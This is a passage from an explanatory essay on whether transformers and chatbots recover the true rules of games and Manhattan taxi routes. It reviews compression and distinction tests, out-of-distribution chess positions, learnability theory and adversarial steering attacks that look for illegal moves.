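recall = |B ∩ D′| / |B| and precision = |B′ ∩ D| / |B′|.

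Recall is the share of real differences that the model reproduces, and precision is the share of the model's differences that are real. In the small game, a model that did not distinguish "1" from "2" would have zero recall for that pair.

A model needs to pass both tests. The Connect-4 guesser allows the same continuations after every sequence, so it scores a perfect 1 on compression and 0 on distinction recall. A model that treated every sequence as a separate case, even when two led to the same position, could do well on distinction and badly on compression.

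Both tests rely on the cut-off, the minimum probability at which a move counts as allowed. Vafa and colleagues set it at 0.01 for each token in their main results.

### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Their largest experiment replaced the board with a street map. They took records of taxi rides within Manhattan from early 2014 and represented the borough as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave a starting point and a destination, then directions such as N or SW, and finally an end marker. A direction is legal if a street leaves the current intersection that way, and the end marker is legal only at the destination. The state is the current intersection and the destination, which gives about 21 million combinations.

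They trained transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, on three kinds of route. The first was the shortest path between the two ends of a real ride. The second, the "noisy" shortest path, was the shortest path after they added random delays to the streets to imitate traffic. The third was a random walk. They report results for an 89-million-parameter model trained on the first kind and 1.5-billion-parameter models trained on the other two.

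| Training routes | Number of routes | Legal next token | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 2.9 million | 100% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 31 million | 100% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 91 million | 100% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The 100% figures are rounded, and none of the models was perfect, though they were very good by ordinary standards. The shortest-paths model found the true shortest route 97% of the time when given a start and a destination that had not appeared together in training. But when two routes had reached the same place and had the same destination, it failed to treat them as equivalent in nine cases out of ten.

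The random-walk model is harder to judge. It separated different states almost perfectly but failed half the compression tests. When Vafa and colleagues compared continuations of only one move, the model passed every test, so the disagreements appeared later in the continuations. They may also have been rare. If each of the 30 continuations had 40 tokens, a pair would pass only if all 1,200 of the model's judgements matched. Disagreement on about one token in 1,700, spread evenly, would lower the score to 0.50.

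The cut-off also makes a large difference. For the random-walk model, a smaller run of the tests with different cut-offs gave these results:

| Cut-off | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

No cut-off gives the model perfect scores, and Vafa and colleagues conclude that it is incoherent at all of them. But scores of 0.79 and 0.97 are much closer to recovery than scores of 0.46 and 1.00, and the rules of the road give no reason to prefer one cut-off over the other. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* criticises the cut-off as ad hoc for this reason, and instead searches for legal sequences after which the model chooses an illegal move.

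The detour test does not depend on a cut-off. Vafa and colleagues let each model produce a route by greedy decoding. At each turn, with some probability, they replaced the model's choice with a random legal one, while keeping the destination within reach.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 52% | 99% |
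| 10% | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% | 74% |

The figures are the share of routes that were valid from start to finish. The shortest-path routes average just under 40 turns, so at a 1% chance per turn only about a third of them would include a detour. The share of valid routes fell by 30 percentage points, which suggests that a single detour was enough to make most of the affected routes invalid. The random-walk model did far better. But when the replacement was always the legal turn that the model ranked lowest, its share of valid routes fell to 51% at the highest detour rate.

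Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the map implied by each model's routes. Their algorithm used real streets wherever a route was valid and added a false street only when the model took a turn that did not exist. Even the random-walk model's map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. They concluded that this model was very far from recovering the real map.

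Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, dispute that diagnosis. They analysed the internal activity of the random-walk model and found an accurate representation of nearly every intersection. They then inspected 146 pairs of routes from the compression test. In every pair, including the 94 that failed, the model correctly represented both routes as ending at the same intersection. The errors arose later, as the model followed the continuations. When they kept the two routes fixed and lengthened the continuations by moving the destination further away, compression precision fell from 0.983 to 0.167 and illegal moves became more common. In their account, the model loses track of its position on long rides of a kind that was rare in training.

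In their rerun of the harshest detour test, about 63% of rides succeeded and about 26% contained an illegal turn, so roughly one in ten failed without breaking any rule. These failures are evidence that the model is worse at finding its way, but not that it has the wrong map.

The model still takes turns that do not exist, and these findings do not make it sound or complete, because recovery is defined by what a model allows and produces. Beckmann and colleagues do give reason to doubt that a low compression score means a model fails to represent that two routes lead to the same place. The score also falls when a model represents its location correctly at the start of a continuation but loses track of it before the end. Strengthening the representation of the correct intersection after every move raised compression precision from 0.524 to 0.691. Errors in tracking location therefore explain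 part of the shortfall, but other causes may contribute.

Changes to the training method have not led models to recover the rules exactly either. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes training a model to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token. Beckmann and colleagues measured a compression precision of 0.556 for such a model, against 0.523 for an ordinary one of the same size. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that training a model to predict several tokens at once also improved compression on the taxi routes.

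### Othello and the effect of good play

Vafa and colleagues gave the same tests to the two Othello networks that Li and colleagues had trained, one on championship games and one on synthetic games of random legal moves.

| Training games | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Championship | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Synthetic | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

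The network trained on synthetic games passes, but the one trained on championship games fails. The two also differed on detours, in which Vafa and colleagues replaced a tenth of the moves with random legal ones. With these detours, 97% of the synthetic network's games stayed legal throughout, compared with only 5% of the championship network's. Without them, both networks scored 100%. That is surprising for the championship network, which Li and colleagues found to be wrong on about one move in twenty. One possible explanation is that greedy decoding from the opening position always produces the same game, so a perfect score may reflect very few different games.

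The synthetic network comes close to recovering the true world model on every measure Vafa and colleagues used. They say it succeeds, but by their own definition it falls slightly short, since its error rate is 0.01% and some of its games became illegal under detours. The cut-off of 0.01 hardly affects this network, because all legal moves are equally likely in random games. With ten legal moves, each should receive a probability of about 0.1, well above the cut-off.

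In championship games, strong players avoid most legal moves. Suppose that in some type of position they make a certain legal move once in 10,000 games. A model that predicted them perfectly would give that move a probability of 0.0001. An actual model might give an illegal move the same probability because training left that much uncertainty. The records contain almost no examples of the legal move and none of the illegal one, so training does little to separate them. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* makes the strong claim that next-token training on high-quality games does not let a model distinguish illegal moves from strategically bad ones. Vafa says in MIT's report that random players make the bad moves that champions would not, so their games show the full set of possibilities.

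This reduces completeness first. At a cut-off of 0.01, even a perfect predictor of champions' moves would seem to exclude many legal moves. Lowering the cut-off would solve this if the model ranked bad legal moves clearly above illegal ones, but the taxi results suggest that models trained on good routes do not. When Vafa and colleagues lowered the cut-off to one in a million, the shortest-paths model still had a distinction recall of only 0.29.

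The amount of data is another possible explanation, as it was for the two Othello networks' error rates. The taxi study is a partial check on this. Its noisy shortest-paths model was much larger than the shortest-paths model and trained on ten times as many routes, but scored about the same on compression and distinction. More examples of efficient driving did not teach it which inefficient routes are allowed. In chess, the number of games seemed to affect legal-move rates more than who played them, but completeness seems to depend more on the kind of play.

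If the trainers already have the rules, they can avoid the problem by changing what the model learns to predict. Some of the chess models in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* were trained to assign equal probability to every square holding a piece that could move, and then to every square the chosen piece could reach. This target doesn't depend on how good a legal move is. But the training gives the model every legal move at each step, so its success would no longer show that the rules can be learned from records of play.

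### A graded definition

A model either recovers the rules exactly or it doesn't, and tests of this depend on turning its probabilities into yes-or-no judgements. *What Languages are Easy to Language-Model?* (2024) objects to that conversion. A language model is a probability distribution and a formal language is a set of strings, so any test that compares them has to treat the model as a classifier. The paper proposes instead to generate strings from an automaton with known probabilities and measure how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. That would work for random play, where the experimenter knows how likely every move is. But the rules of chess specify only which moves are legal, so they provide no probabilities to compare with.

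Laufer and Kleinberg (2025), in *Measuring Rule-Following in Language Models*, keep the Myhill-Nerode idea but replace the yes-or-no judgements with two numbers. A model (ε, δ)-matches an automaton if it meets two conditions:

1. After any two sequences that lead to the same state, its behaviour differs by no more than ε.
2. After any two sequences that lead to different states, the probability it gives to continuations that the automaton treats differently diverges by at least δ.

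A good model has a small ε and a large δ. The measure of the difference is called Myhill-Nerode divergence, and the framework was tried on transformers trained on artificial languages.

In the two-column game, the sequences "1,2" and "2,1" lead to the same state, so a model that gave column 1 a probability of 0.50 after one and 0.49 after the other would show only a small difference, even if a cut-off fell between the two numbers. The games "1" and "2" lead to different states. If the players choose at random among legal moves, the continuation 1,1,1 has a probability of 1/8 after "2" and zero after "1". A model that failed to distinguish these states would give 1,1,1 the same probability after both games.

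This definition lets us say that one model is closer to the rules than another, which exact recovery does not. It does not specify how small ε and how large δ must be for a model to have learned the rules. Using a single δ for all pairs of states is also a problem in long games. If only a very long or very unlikely continuation separates two states, even a perfect model gives it little probability, so δ has to be tiny. Training on good play probably makes this worse, because a model trained on champions' games will give almost no probability to a continuation that contains a blunder, even when that continuation is what separates two positions.

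### What examples alone can teach

Could any learner recover the rules from examples of legal play? Mark Gold studied a general version of this question in 1967. In his model, a language is a set of strings, and the learner has a list of candidate languages, one of which is the true one. An adversary shows it strings from the true language in any order, as long as every string eventually appears. After each string, the learner names a candidate, and it succeeds if its answer is always right from some point on. Like a model trained on game records, the learner never sees an example labelled as illegal.

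Gold proved that no method can always succeed, even if the candidates are only the languages that finite automata can recognise. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, give a version of the proof with integers instead of strings. The candidates include the set of all integers and, for each starting point, the set of all integers from there upwards. An adversary shows the learner 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. The learner must eventually guess "0 and upwards", or it would fail if that were the answer. The adversary then shows it −1 and continues upwards until the learner guesses "−1 and upwards", then shows it −2, and repeats this for ever. Every integer eventually appears, so the right answer is "all integers", but the learner keeps returning to wrong answers.

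A cautious learner can therefore always be too narrow. Guessing a larger language does not help in general. As *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) explains, every string from the true language also belongs to the larger one, so a learner that guesses too large never sees a counterexample and keeps its wrong guess.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan changed the task from naming the true language to generating strings from it. Their learner only has to reach a point after which every string it produces is new and belongs to that language. They proved that one method achieves this for any list of candidate languages, even an infinite one. The method keeps narrowing the range of strings it will produce to stay inside the true language, and it may end up producing only a small part of that language. It therefore eventually becomes sound but may never be complete. *Verification of the Implicit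 World Model in a Generative Model* concludes from this that a model trained on samples can at best be sound.

That summarizes the general theorems fairly, but it does not show that a network cannot learn the rules of chess from games. Gold's result concerns methods that must work for every language on an infinite list. A network with a fixed number of parameters, each stored with limited precision, can represent only finitely many sets of rules, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan note that a learner can identify the true language in the limit when the list is finite. But no fixed number of examples guarantees success. If the candidates are "all strings" and "strings of even length", a learner that has seen a million strings of even length cannot rule out that the next will have odd length.

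In practice, the records come from players rather than an adversary, so a move's absence can be evidence that it is illegal. Suppose that in a certain kind of position a random player has 30 legal moves. The chance that it would never play a particular one of them in 300 such positions is (29/30)³⁰⁰, or less than one in 25,000. If a move never appears in those positions, that is strong evidence that the rules forbid it, provided that the model can recognise the positions as similar. Absence from expert games is much weaker evidence, because experts avoid bad moves on purpose. In one respect, expert games are worse for learning the rules than the records from Gold's adversary, which must eventually include every legal string.

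### Whether recovery is too much to ask

Nobody would test a human chess player for exact recovery, which is a reason to doubt that it is the right standard. People who know the rules still make mistakes, and no one could check their own judgement in every legal position. If exact recovery were necessary, probably no human player would have learned the rules. The synthetic Othello network also fails, though it comes closer than any other model in these experiments. Failing to recover the rules exactly is therefore weak evidence that a model has not learned them.

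However, we do expect people to know all the kinds of move the rules allow. A teacher would correct a pupil who never made an illegal move but believed that pawns could not advance two squares, and would discover the mistake by asking. A strong player can say at once that it is legal to leave a queen where a pawn can take it, even if she would do it less than once in a hundred games. If we looked only at how often she chose the move and applied a cut-off of 0.01, we would wrongly conclude that she thought it was illegal. A network trained only on move lists cannot answer questions, so we have to judge it by its probabilities, which makes the test harsher for the network than for a person.

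We apply the idea behind the compression test to people too. If a player said that a capture was legal when the game had reached a position by one order of moves, but illegal when it had reached the same position by another, we would suspect that she had misunderstood something. A tester can check chatbots for this kind of consistency by asking them questions, which involves no cut-off. Vafa and colleagues gave several chatbots puzzles about three people and three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues fixed the whole arrangement. The researchers then gave it two sets of clues that left the same arrangements open, and asked whether up to five further statements were possible. Its answers for the two sets were consistent in only 21% of cases. If its answers were independent, that would mean agreement on about 73% of individual statements, which is poor for a puzzle with only six possible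 arrangements. GPT-4 is an old model, and the result may not hold for its successors.

The objection is therefore a reason not to require a perfect score before saying a network has learned the rules, but it is a much weaker reason to dismiss a score near zero. Li and colleagues' two Othello networks had the same design and vocabulary, yet the championship network scored 0.00 on compression and the other scored 0.98. Someone who accepts 0.98 as good enough can still take the 0.00 as a sign that the championship network handles the same position differently depending on the moves that led to it.

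## Unfamiliar positions and games chosen to cause errors

A legal-move rate is an average over a set of positions, usually taken from ordinary play. We can use any of three standards to judge whether a model has learned the rules. Let L(s) be 1 if the model's move after the legal sequence s is legal, and 0 if it is illegal.

1. On typical games, the measure is the average of L(s) over games like those in the training data.
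2. On unfamiliar positions, it is the average over out-of-distribution positions, meaning legal positions unlike those in the training data.
3. In the worst case, it is the lowest value of L(s) anywhere. This is 1 if the model is sound, and 0 if even one legal sequence leads it to an illegal move.

The lenient argument usually cites typical games, while the strict argument applies a worst-case standard. The case for testing unfamiliar positions is that the rules are the same in every position. A bishop moves diagonally both in a well-known opening and on a board that nobody has ever seen. A player who knows that rule can apply it to both boards, unlike a player who has learned only what usually happens in the opening. If a model's legal-move rate falls sharply as positions become less familiar, something other than the rules must have produced part of its success in the familiar ones.

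This reasoning assumes that the unfamiliar positions are not harder for some other reason. Positions differ in which rules come into play and in how many of the possible moves are legal. A player who had never understood check would do well in the opening, where checks are rare, and badly wherever kings were under attack, whether or not the positions were familiar.

### Chatbots on random boards

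In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026), Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker tested five general-purpose models on three kinds of positions, with 500 of each. The familiar positions had each occurred in at least 1,000 games in a database of games between strong players. To make the "near" positions, they played ten random legal moves for each side from the starting position and discarded any result that was in the database. For the third kind, they placed the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares, then discarded positions that the rules make impossible.

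The prompt gave the position as a line of code that lists what stands on each square, so the models did not have to track the moves of a game. They had to give the best move in two notations with a short reason, and were warned that an illegal move would count as a failure. The table gives the share of illegal moves. The GPT-5 rows are based on the notation that names the move's start and end squares, and the other rows on standard chess notation.

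| Model and setting | Familiar | Near | Random placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, lowest reasoning | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, lowest reasoning | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12.4% |

Every model was worst at making legal moves on the random boards. Pleiss and colleagues consider this better evidence of a failure to generalise than the drop in the quality of the models' legal moves, because a good move may be harder to find in a strange position. Checking whether a move is legal means following a fixed procedure, which takes no judgement. They conclude that the models rely on patterns tied to familiar arrangements of pieces.

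Part of Claude's 72.0% illegal-move rate comes from a limit on the length of its answers. Anthropic's interface requires a limit, and the researchers set it at 1,024 tokens, which is more than enough for a move and a few sentences. On 200 of the 500 random boards, Claude ignored the requested format and reached the limit while reasoning in prose. Almost all of these answers counted as illegal. Without them the rate is 54.3%, but that may be too low, since Claude may have written more on difficult positions. If all 200 answers would have ended in legal moves, Claude would have made about 163 illegal moves on the 500 boards. This gives a firmer lower bound of 33%, which is still 15 times its rate on familiar positions.

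A more serious problem is that randomly placed pieces often attack a king. The side to move was in check on 54.0% of the random boards, compared with 3.4% of the near positions and 0.4% of the familiar ones. A player in check must get out of it immediately, which rules out most otherwise legal moves. In one published example, GPT-3.5 promoted a pawn and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning captured with a knight, and both moves left White's king in check. Depending on the model, between 57% and 97% of the illegal moves on random boards came in positions with a check.

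GPT-5 with moderate reasoning was at the high end of that range. Its published rates imply about 59 illegal moves on the 270 boards with a check and two on the other 230. So when there was no check, more than 99% of its moves were legal on boards unlike anything in human play. Only two of the 500 familiar positions involved a check, so they hardly tested the rule about it.

Check does not explain everything, though. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning faced 17 checks in the near positions and answered all of them legally. If it had failed at the rate it showed on random boards, 21.9%, it would have had only about a 1.5% chance of doing so. Checks on random boards may be harder to answer, since stray pieces can attack the king from several directions and cover its escape squares, but the unfamiliar surroundings may matter too. When Pleiss and colleagues left out all positions with a check, every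 model still did worse on random boards than on near positions. GPT-4o's illegal rate was 32.7% on near positions and 51.7% on random boards.

The coded description of the board could also cause errors. Language models split text into tokens according to how often strings occur, so the code for a random position may be split into less familiar tokens than the code for a common one. Pleiss and colleagues reply that a system with a robust grasp of the game should cope with this. But a model that misreads the board may still have learned how the pieces move, and the study did not test other ways of describing the position.

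Three of the four rows in the table show models at their lowest reasoning settings, where they must answer almost immediately. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 used about 3,400 tokens on a familiar position and 17,000 on a random board, and its rate of illegal moves on random boards fell from 65.0% to 12.4%. The trained network probably contains what it needs to apply most of the rules to an unfamiliar position, but it cannot do so reliably without working through the position first. GPT-5 did this checking itself. In *Generalization or Memorization?*, an outside program checked a small general-purpose model's moves on checkmate puzzles, so the rise in valid moves from 19.3% to 95.3% is evidence of the rules built into that program rather than of what the model had learned.

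The newest model in the study, Claude Opus 4.6, came out in February 2026. Several later models make legal moves at least 99% of the time in the leaderboard games described earlier, some of which are played against an opponent that moves at random. The rates in the table may therefore not apply to these models.

### A network trained on chess positions

A network trained only on chess gave very different results. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a 270-million-parameter model on about 525 million positions from Lichess games, each paired with the move that Stockfish judged best. The model received the same kind of coded description as the chatbots and chose among 1,968 possible moves, and the program did not prevent it from choosing an illegal one.

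Before training, the researchers removed every position that can only arise after a pawn has promoted, such as one with three white queens or with two white bishops on squares of the same colour. These positions made up less than half a percent of the data, but removing them guaranteed that the model had not been trained on any. The researchers then tested the model on such positions and on several other kinds that could not have been in the training data.

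| Test positions | Number | Legal moves |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions | 1,000 | 100% |
| Ordinary puzzles | 1,000 | 100% |
| Puzzles with extra pieces or same-coloured bishops | 1,000 | 99.6% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 1,000 | 97.2% |
| Game positions with same-coloured bishops | 1,000 | 97.6% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 959 | 96.45% |
| Other shuffled starting positions | 1,000 | 97.0% |
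| Up to 15 white knights and 4 white rooks | 1,000 | 90.2% |

Chess960 is a chess variant that shuffles the starting order of the pieces behind the pawns. Mészáros and colleagues conclude that the model applies the rules to boards very different from those it trained on, and so has learned more than the statistics of its data. The 2026 conference version, *Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers*, keeps this conclusion about legality but describes the model's strategic reasoning as more limited.

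The gap between legality and strategy is clearest on the boards full of knights. The model's moves there were legal 90.2% of the time, but it found Stockfish's preferred move on only 2.0% of the boards. It had no good moves to recall from similar positions, so its moves can't have been legal just because it was recalling good ones.

The model seems to have a specific weakness with pins. All four of its illegal moves in the puzzles involved a pinned piece, which may not move because it shields its own king. It failed in about 1.2% of the 342 puzzles that had a pinned piece on the board. Pins and checks both depend on the rule that a player may not leave the king under attack, and most of GPT-5's errors on random boards broke the same rule.

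Some of the other scores are less impressive than they look. In a shuffled starting position, any pawn can advance one or two squares, so a program that always moved the same pawn would score 100%. Mészáros and colleagues list the model's first moves in the 959 Chess960 positions, including 851 pawn moves and 74 knight moves. The remaining 34 exactly match the number of illegal moves implied by the model's legal-move rate of 96.45%. Only pawns and knights can move at the start, so it seems that almost a third of the model's attempts at something other than a pawn move were illegal. In the openings familiar to the model, the knights start on b1 and g1, but in a shuffled position they are often elsewhere.

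The model also played whole games against versions of Stockfish weakened to different degrees. Its moves were legal 99.92% of the time in standard chess and 99.36% in Chess960, where Stockfish had already made the first ten moves for each side. In Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, 95.96% of the model's moves were legal.

Mészáros and colleagues suggest that promotions may explain why the model's rate of legal moves in standard chess fell short of 100%, since 0.29% of the positions in which it had to move were of the kinds they had removed from training. Promotions probably account for only a small part of the errors. If the model erred on 2.8% of those positions, as it did on the test positions with extra pieces, they would account for an error rate of about 0.008%, a tenth of the observed 0.08%. The other errors presumably arose in ordinary positions. The model made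 no errors on a test of 2,000 ordinary positions, but that result is compatible with an error rate of up to about 0.15%.

Training is one likely reason this model held up when the chatbots did not. The model trained on half a billion positions, each paired with a legal move, and went through them nearly five times. Chess makes up a small part of a chatbot's training text, and much of the chess text is move lists and commentary, not coded positions.

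The two sets of tests also differ in difficulty. On the boards full of knights, Black has only a king, so White can't be in check or have a pinned piece, and the rule that caused most of the trouble on the random boards hardly comes up. The shuffled starting positions contain no checks or pins either. By this measure the boards with 15 knights are easier than the random ones, even though they are stranger. Running the chess network on the random boards would help separate the effect of training from the effect of the positions, and Pleiss and colleagues propose an experiment of this kind with a similar network.

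Even so, the results are strong evidence against one reading of the chatbot study, that networks of this type can make legal moves only in positions similar to those in their training data. They do not show that a network can keep track of the board from a list of moves, because this network always received the current board as input.

Another way to distinguish following the rules from playing by habit is to choose positions where the two lead to different moves. In *Atomic Chess as a Counterfactual Benchmark for Quantifying Rule-Conditioned Generalization*, Co and Konuganti propose doing this with atomic chess, which has the same board, pieces and notation as ordinary chess, but a capture also blows up the neighbouring pieces. Their benchmark selects positions where the ordinary rules conflict with the stated variant rule, so a model that plays from habit will make mistakes. Most of the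 unfamiliar positions above lack such a conflict, and in many of them a model would play the same move by habit as by following the rules.

### From real games to random ones

If a model receives only moves, researchers can test it on unfamiliar input by using games that no one would play. In *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction*, Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues (2025) took the Othello network that Li and colleagues had trained on championship games and gave it 1,000 games of random legal moves. They cut each game off at different points and checked whether the network's next move was legal.

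The network's moves were legal 95% of the time on average across all lengths, but it did worse in the middle of the game than at either end. After 15 random moves, its 16th was legal 88% of the time. Rohekar and colleagues suggest that it may rely on memorised surface patterns for the first few moves, since there are only four legal moves at the start. They ran the same kind of test, with random sequences of 10 to 40 moves, on the chess model that Toshniwal and colleagues had trained on human games. Its legal-move rate fell steadily as the sequences got longer.

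The network's average legal-move rate was about 95% both in random games and in championship games it had not seen, where Li and colleagues found it was wrong on 5.17% of positions. This suggests that the drop to 88% at move 16 of the random games was not caused by their unfamiliarity. The two experiments may have weighted positions differently, so the matching averages could be partly luck. Even so, the drop is evidence of a transfer problem only if the network does better at move 16 of championship games, and it might not.

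The comparison also suggests another explanation for a result in the last section. When Vafa and colleagues replaced a tenth of this network's moves with random legal ones, only 5% of its games stayed legal throughout. But a network that made legal moves 95% of the time would get through the remaining 54 or so moves of a game without an error only about 6% of the time. The random moves may have exposed an error rate that was there all along but hidden by greedy decoding. Either way, the network is unreliable in Othello, but the evidence doesn't show whether unfamiliar games make it any worse.

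### An opponent that looks for errors

To meet the worst-case standard, a model has to make a legal move after every possible sequence of moves, and there are far too many sequences to test. András Balogh and Márk Jelasity therefore built opponents that search for sequences that cause errors. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, they trained 24 chess models of about 86 million parameters each, using six collections of games and four training methods, and had each model play Black against several opponents. An opponent could make only legal moves, and it succeeded if the model, using greedy decoding, replied with an illegal one.

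Their strongest opponent has access to the model's probabilities. On each turn it does the following:

1. It lists every legal move for White.
2. For each of these, it finds the highest probability that the model would give to any illegal reply.
3. It plays the move for which that probability is greatest.

Each model played 1,000 games against the attack, starting from different ten-move openings taken from its training data. None of the 24 models was sound. The four models trained on 10 million random games make legal moves between 99.85% and 99.89% of the time in unseen games, but the attack succeeded against them in 97.2% to 99.2% of games.

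Among the models trained by ordinary next-token prediction, the two that learned from large collections of purposeful games did much better. One learned from 8 million games that Stockfish played against other engines, and the other from 16 million human games from Lichess. The table compares the Lichess model with one trained the same way on random games. The random mover in the second row picks any legal move without using the model.

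| | 16 million Lichess games | 10 million random games |
|---|---|---|
| Legal moves in unseen games | 99.85% | 99.86% |
| Games failed against a random mover | 10.7% | 67.3% |
| Games failed against the steering attack | about 39% | 97.2% |

These two models are indistinguishable on typical games but perform very differently against an opponent, which is a good reason not to treat a legal-move rate as a measure of soundness. The result also seems to reverse that of the compression and distinction tests, in which training on random games produced the better model.

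Balogh and Jelasity suspected that the Lichess model only looked sounder because it had learned to predict sensible moves, which lead back to positions like those in its training data. To test this, they began the games with random legal moves that were not in that data.

| Opening | Failed against a random mover | Failed against the steering attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10 moves from training games | 10.7% | about 39% |
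| 20 random moves | 24.4% | 66.7% |
| 40 random moves | 36.0% | 78.5% |
| 60 random moves | 49.5% | 86.4% |

The model failed more often as the openings became more random, even against an opponent that was not trying to cause errors. Balogh and Jelasity infer that the model has not captured the abstract rules by which one position turns into the next. How well the results support this inference depends on how the model failed in these games, which cannot be determined from the success rates alone.

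### What the attacks count as a failure

An attack also counts as successful if the model predicts that the game is over when it is not. Against the model in the table that was trained on random games, the steering attack produced an illegal move in 44.5% of games and a wrong ending in 50.2%. Every game in that training set ended according to the rules, so a wrong ending is a real mistake about when a game finishes. But people who ask whether a model knows the rules are usually asking whether it makes legal moves.

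A wrong ending by the Lichess model may be a resignation rather than a mistake. About 70% of its training games stopped early, usually because a player resigned after a blunder, and the notation marks resignation and checkmate the same way. When the opponent played the legal move the model ranked highest, 21.2% of games failed through a wrong ending and 3.0% through an illegal move, and many of those endings could be resignations. Random openings often leave one side far behind, so resignations may also explain some of the rise in the second table.

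The two models are much closer together when only illegal moves are counted. Against the random mover, the Lichess model made an illegal move in 4.9% of games, and the model trained on random games did so in 9.3%. These rates are only slightly higher than the models' legal-move rates on typical games would predict. The Lichess model made about 25 moves in an average game against the random mover, so its legal-move rate of 99.85% predicts an illegal move in about 3.7% of such games. The other model made about 53 moves per game, and its rate of 99.86% predicts about 7.2%.

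### Games longer than any in training

Balogh and Jelasity trained their models on games of at most 150 moves, counting each player's turn as one move. Many of the models become extremely unreliable as soon as a game passes that length. The models trained to give equal probability to every legal move, as described in the last section, are affected most. One of these, trained on the Lichess games, had the highest legal-move rate of all 24 models, 99.98%, yet it failed in 91.4% of its games against the random mover. Those games lasted 132 moves on average after the ten-move opening, so a large share of the failures must have come near or beyond the 150-move limit.

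The models probably break down because they receive meaningless information about where they are in the game. The GPT-2 design uses a separate set of parameters for each place in the sequence, and training never adjusts the ones for places that no training game reaches. Balogh and Jelasity take the breakdown as a sign that the models have no abstract, length-independent representation of the board. That may be too strong, since a network could represent the board accurately for 150 moves and fail to on the 151st because its input had become garbled.

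Game length also distorts the comparison between models. A model that imitates good players beats a random mover quickly, and its games against one lasted only about 50 moves after the opening. A model that chooses evenly among legal moves seldom checkmates, so its games continue until they reach the length limit. The Lichess model therefore appears sound partly because it wins before it makes an illegal move.

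But length cannot explain the most striking result, in which the steering attack succeeded 97.2% of the time against the next-token model trained on random games and needed only 51.5 moves on average. Balogh and Jelasity repeated the experiment with 24 models based on LLaMA, a newer design from Meta that encodes places in the sequence differently. Some of these could produce legal moves past move 150, but most of their errors came earlier, and the attack succeeded against the Lichess version in 65.9% of games. The limit explains why some models fail in very long games, but it does not explain the errors in shorter ones.

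### What a search would find in any imperfect player

The steering attack examines every legal move before choosing one, and a search this thorough will find errors in a model that makes very few. Suppose that a model's illegal moves are scattered at random over positions, at a rate of 0.14%. There are about 30 legal moves in a typical chess position, so on each turn the attacker can choose among 30 positions to give the model. The chance that at least one of them produces an error is

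1 − 0.9986³⁰ ≈ 4.1%,

and the attacker would have to wait about 24 turns on average to find one. The real model with an error rate of 0.14%, the one trained on 10 million random games, lasted about 26 turns. The match is closer than the assumptions deserve, since the attacker looks at the probabilities of illegal replies and not directly at whether the reply will be illegal, and its successes include wrong endings. But it means that a success rate of 97% is roughly what we should expect against a model that is wrong about one position in 700 for no systematic reason. The figure adds little to what the legal-move rate already implied.

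By the same calculation, if the Lichess model's 0.15% error rate were scattered at random, it would fail in about two thirds of games that lasted 25 turns. After ordinary openings, it failed in only about 39%. Its errors seem to occur in positions that are harder for the attacker to reach from a normal opening. Random openings bring the game closer to those positions, which fits the explanation that good moves keep this model in familiar positions.

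Balogh and Jelasity argue that the attack exposes whole regions of weakness rather than isolated errors, because it still works when the model samples from its four most probable tokens at each step, although the attack assumes greedy decoding. This is fairly convincing for the next-token model trained on random games. With sampling, the attack succeeded in 95.8% of games, while an opponent that played the moves the model rated most probable succeeded in 31.5%. For the Lichess model, the figures were 65.4% and 62.3%, so the attack found little that this opponent would not also have found.

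The kinds of error are more informative than the number. The steering attack led models to try to move a missing piece or an opponent's piece less often than the weaker opponents did. Such a move would be a clear sign that the model had lost track of the position. The attack more often led models to try to move a piece that was blocked or could not answer a check, or to make a mistake such as jumping over another piece. Some of these errors could still come from losing track of the position. But they resemble the errors in the other chess experiments, where pins and checks caused much of the trouble, and they suggest that these models are least reliable at applying rules that involve several pieces at once.

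The search objection therefore makes the percentages much weaker evidence, but it does not show that the models are sound. Every successful attack produces a legal game after which the model's first choice breaks the rules, and under greedy decoding the model will repeat the error whenever someone replays that game. A model that errs once in 700 positions may be good enough against an opponent who is only trying to win, but it will make an illegal move or wrongly end the game almost every time against one who can inspect its probabilities and choose the positions.

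## Not knowing a rule and failing to apply it

At the World Blitz Championship in December 2017, Magnus Carlsen had the grandmaster Ernesto Inarkiev in check. Inarkiev illegally left his king in check and gave check himself. He had known the rule for most of his life, and nobody took his move as a sign that he had never learned it.

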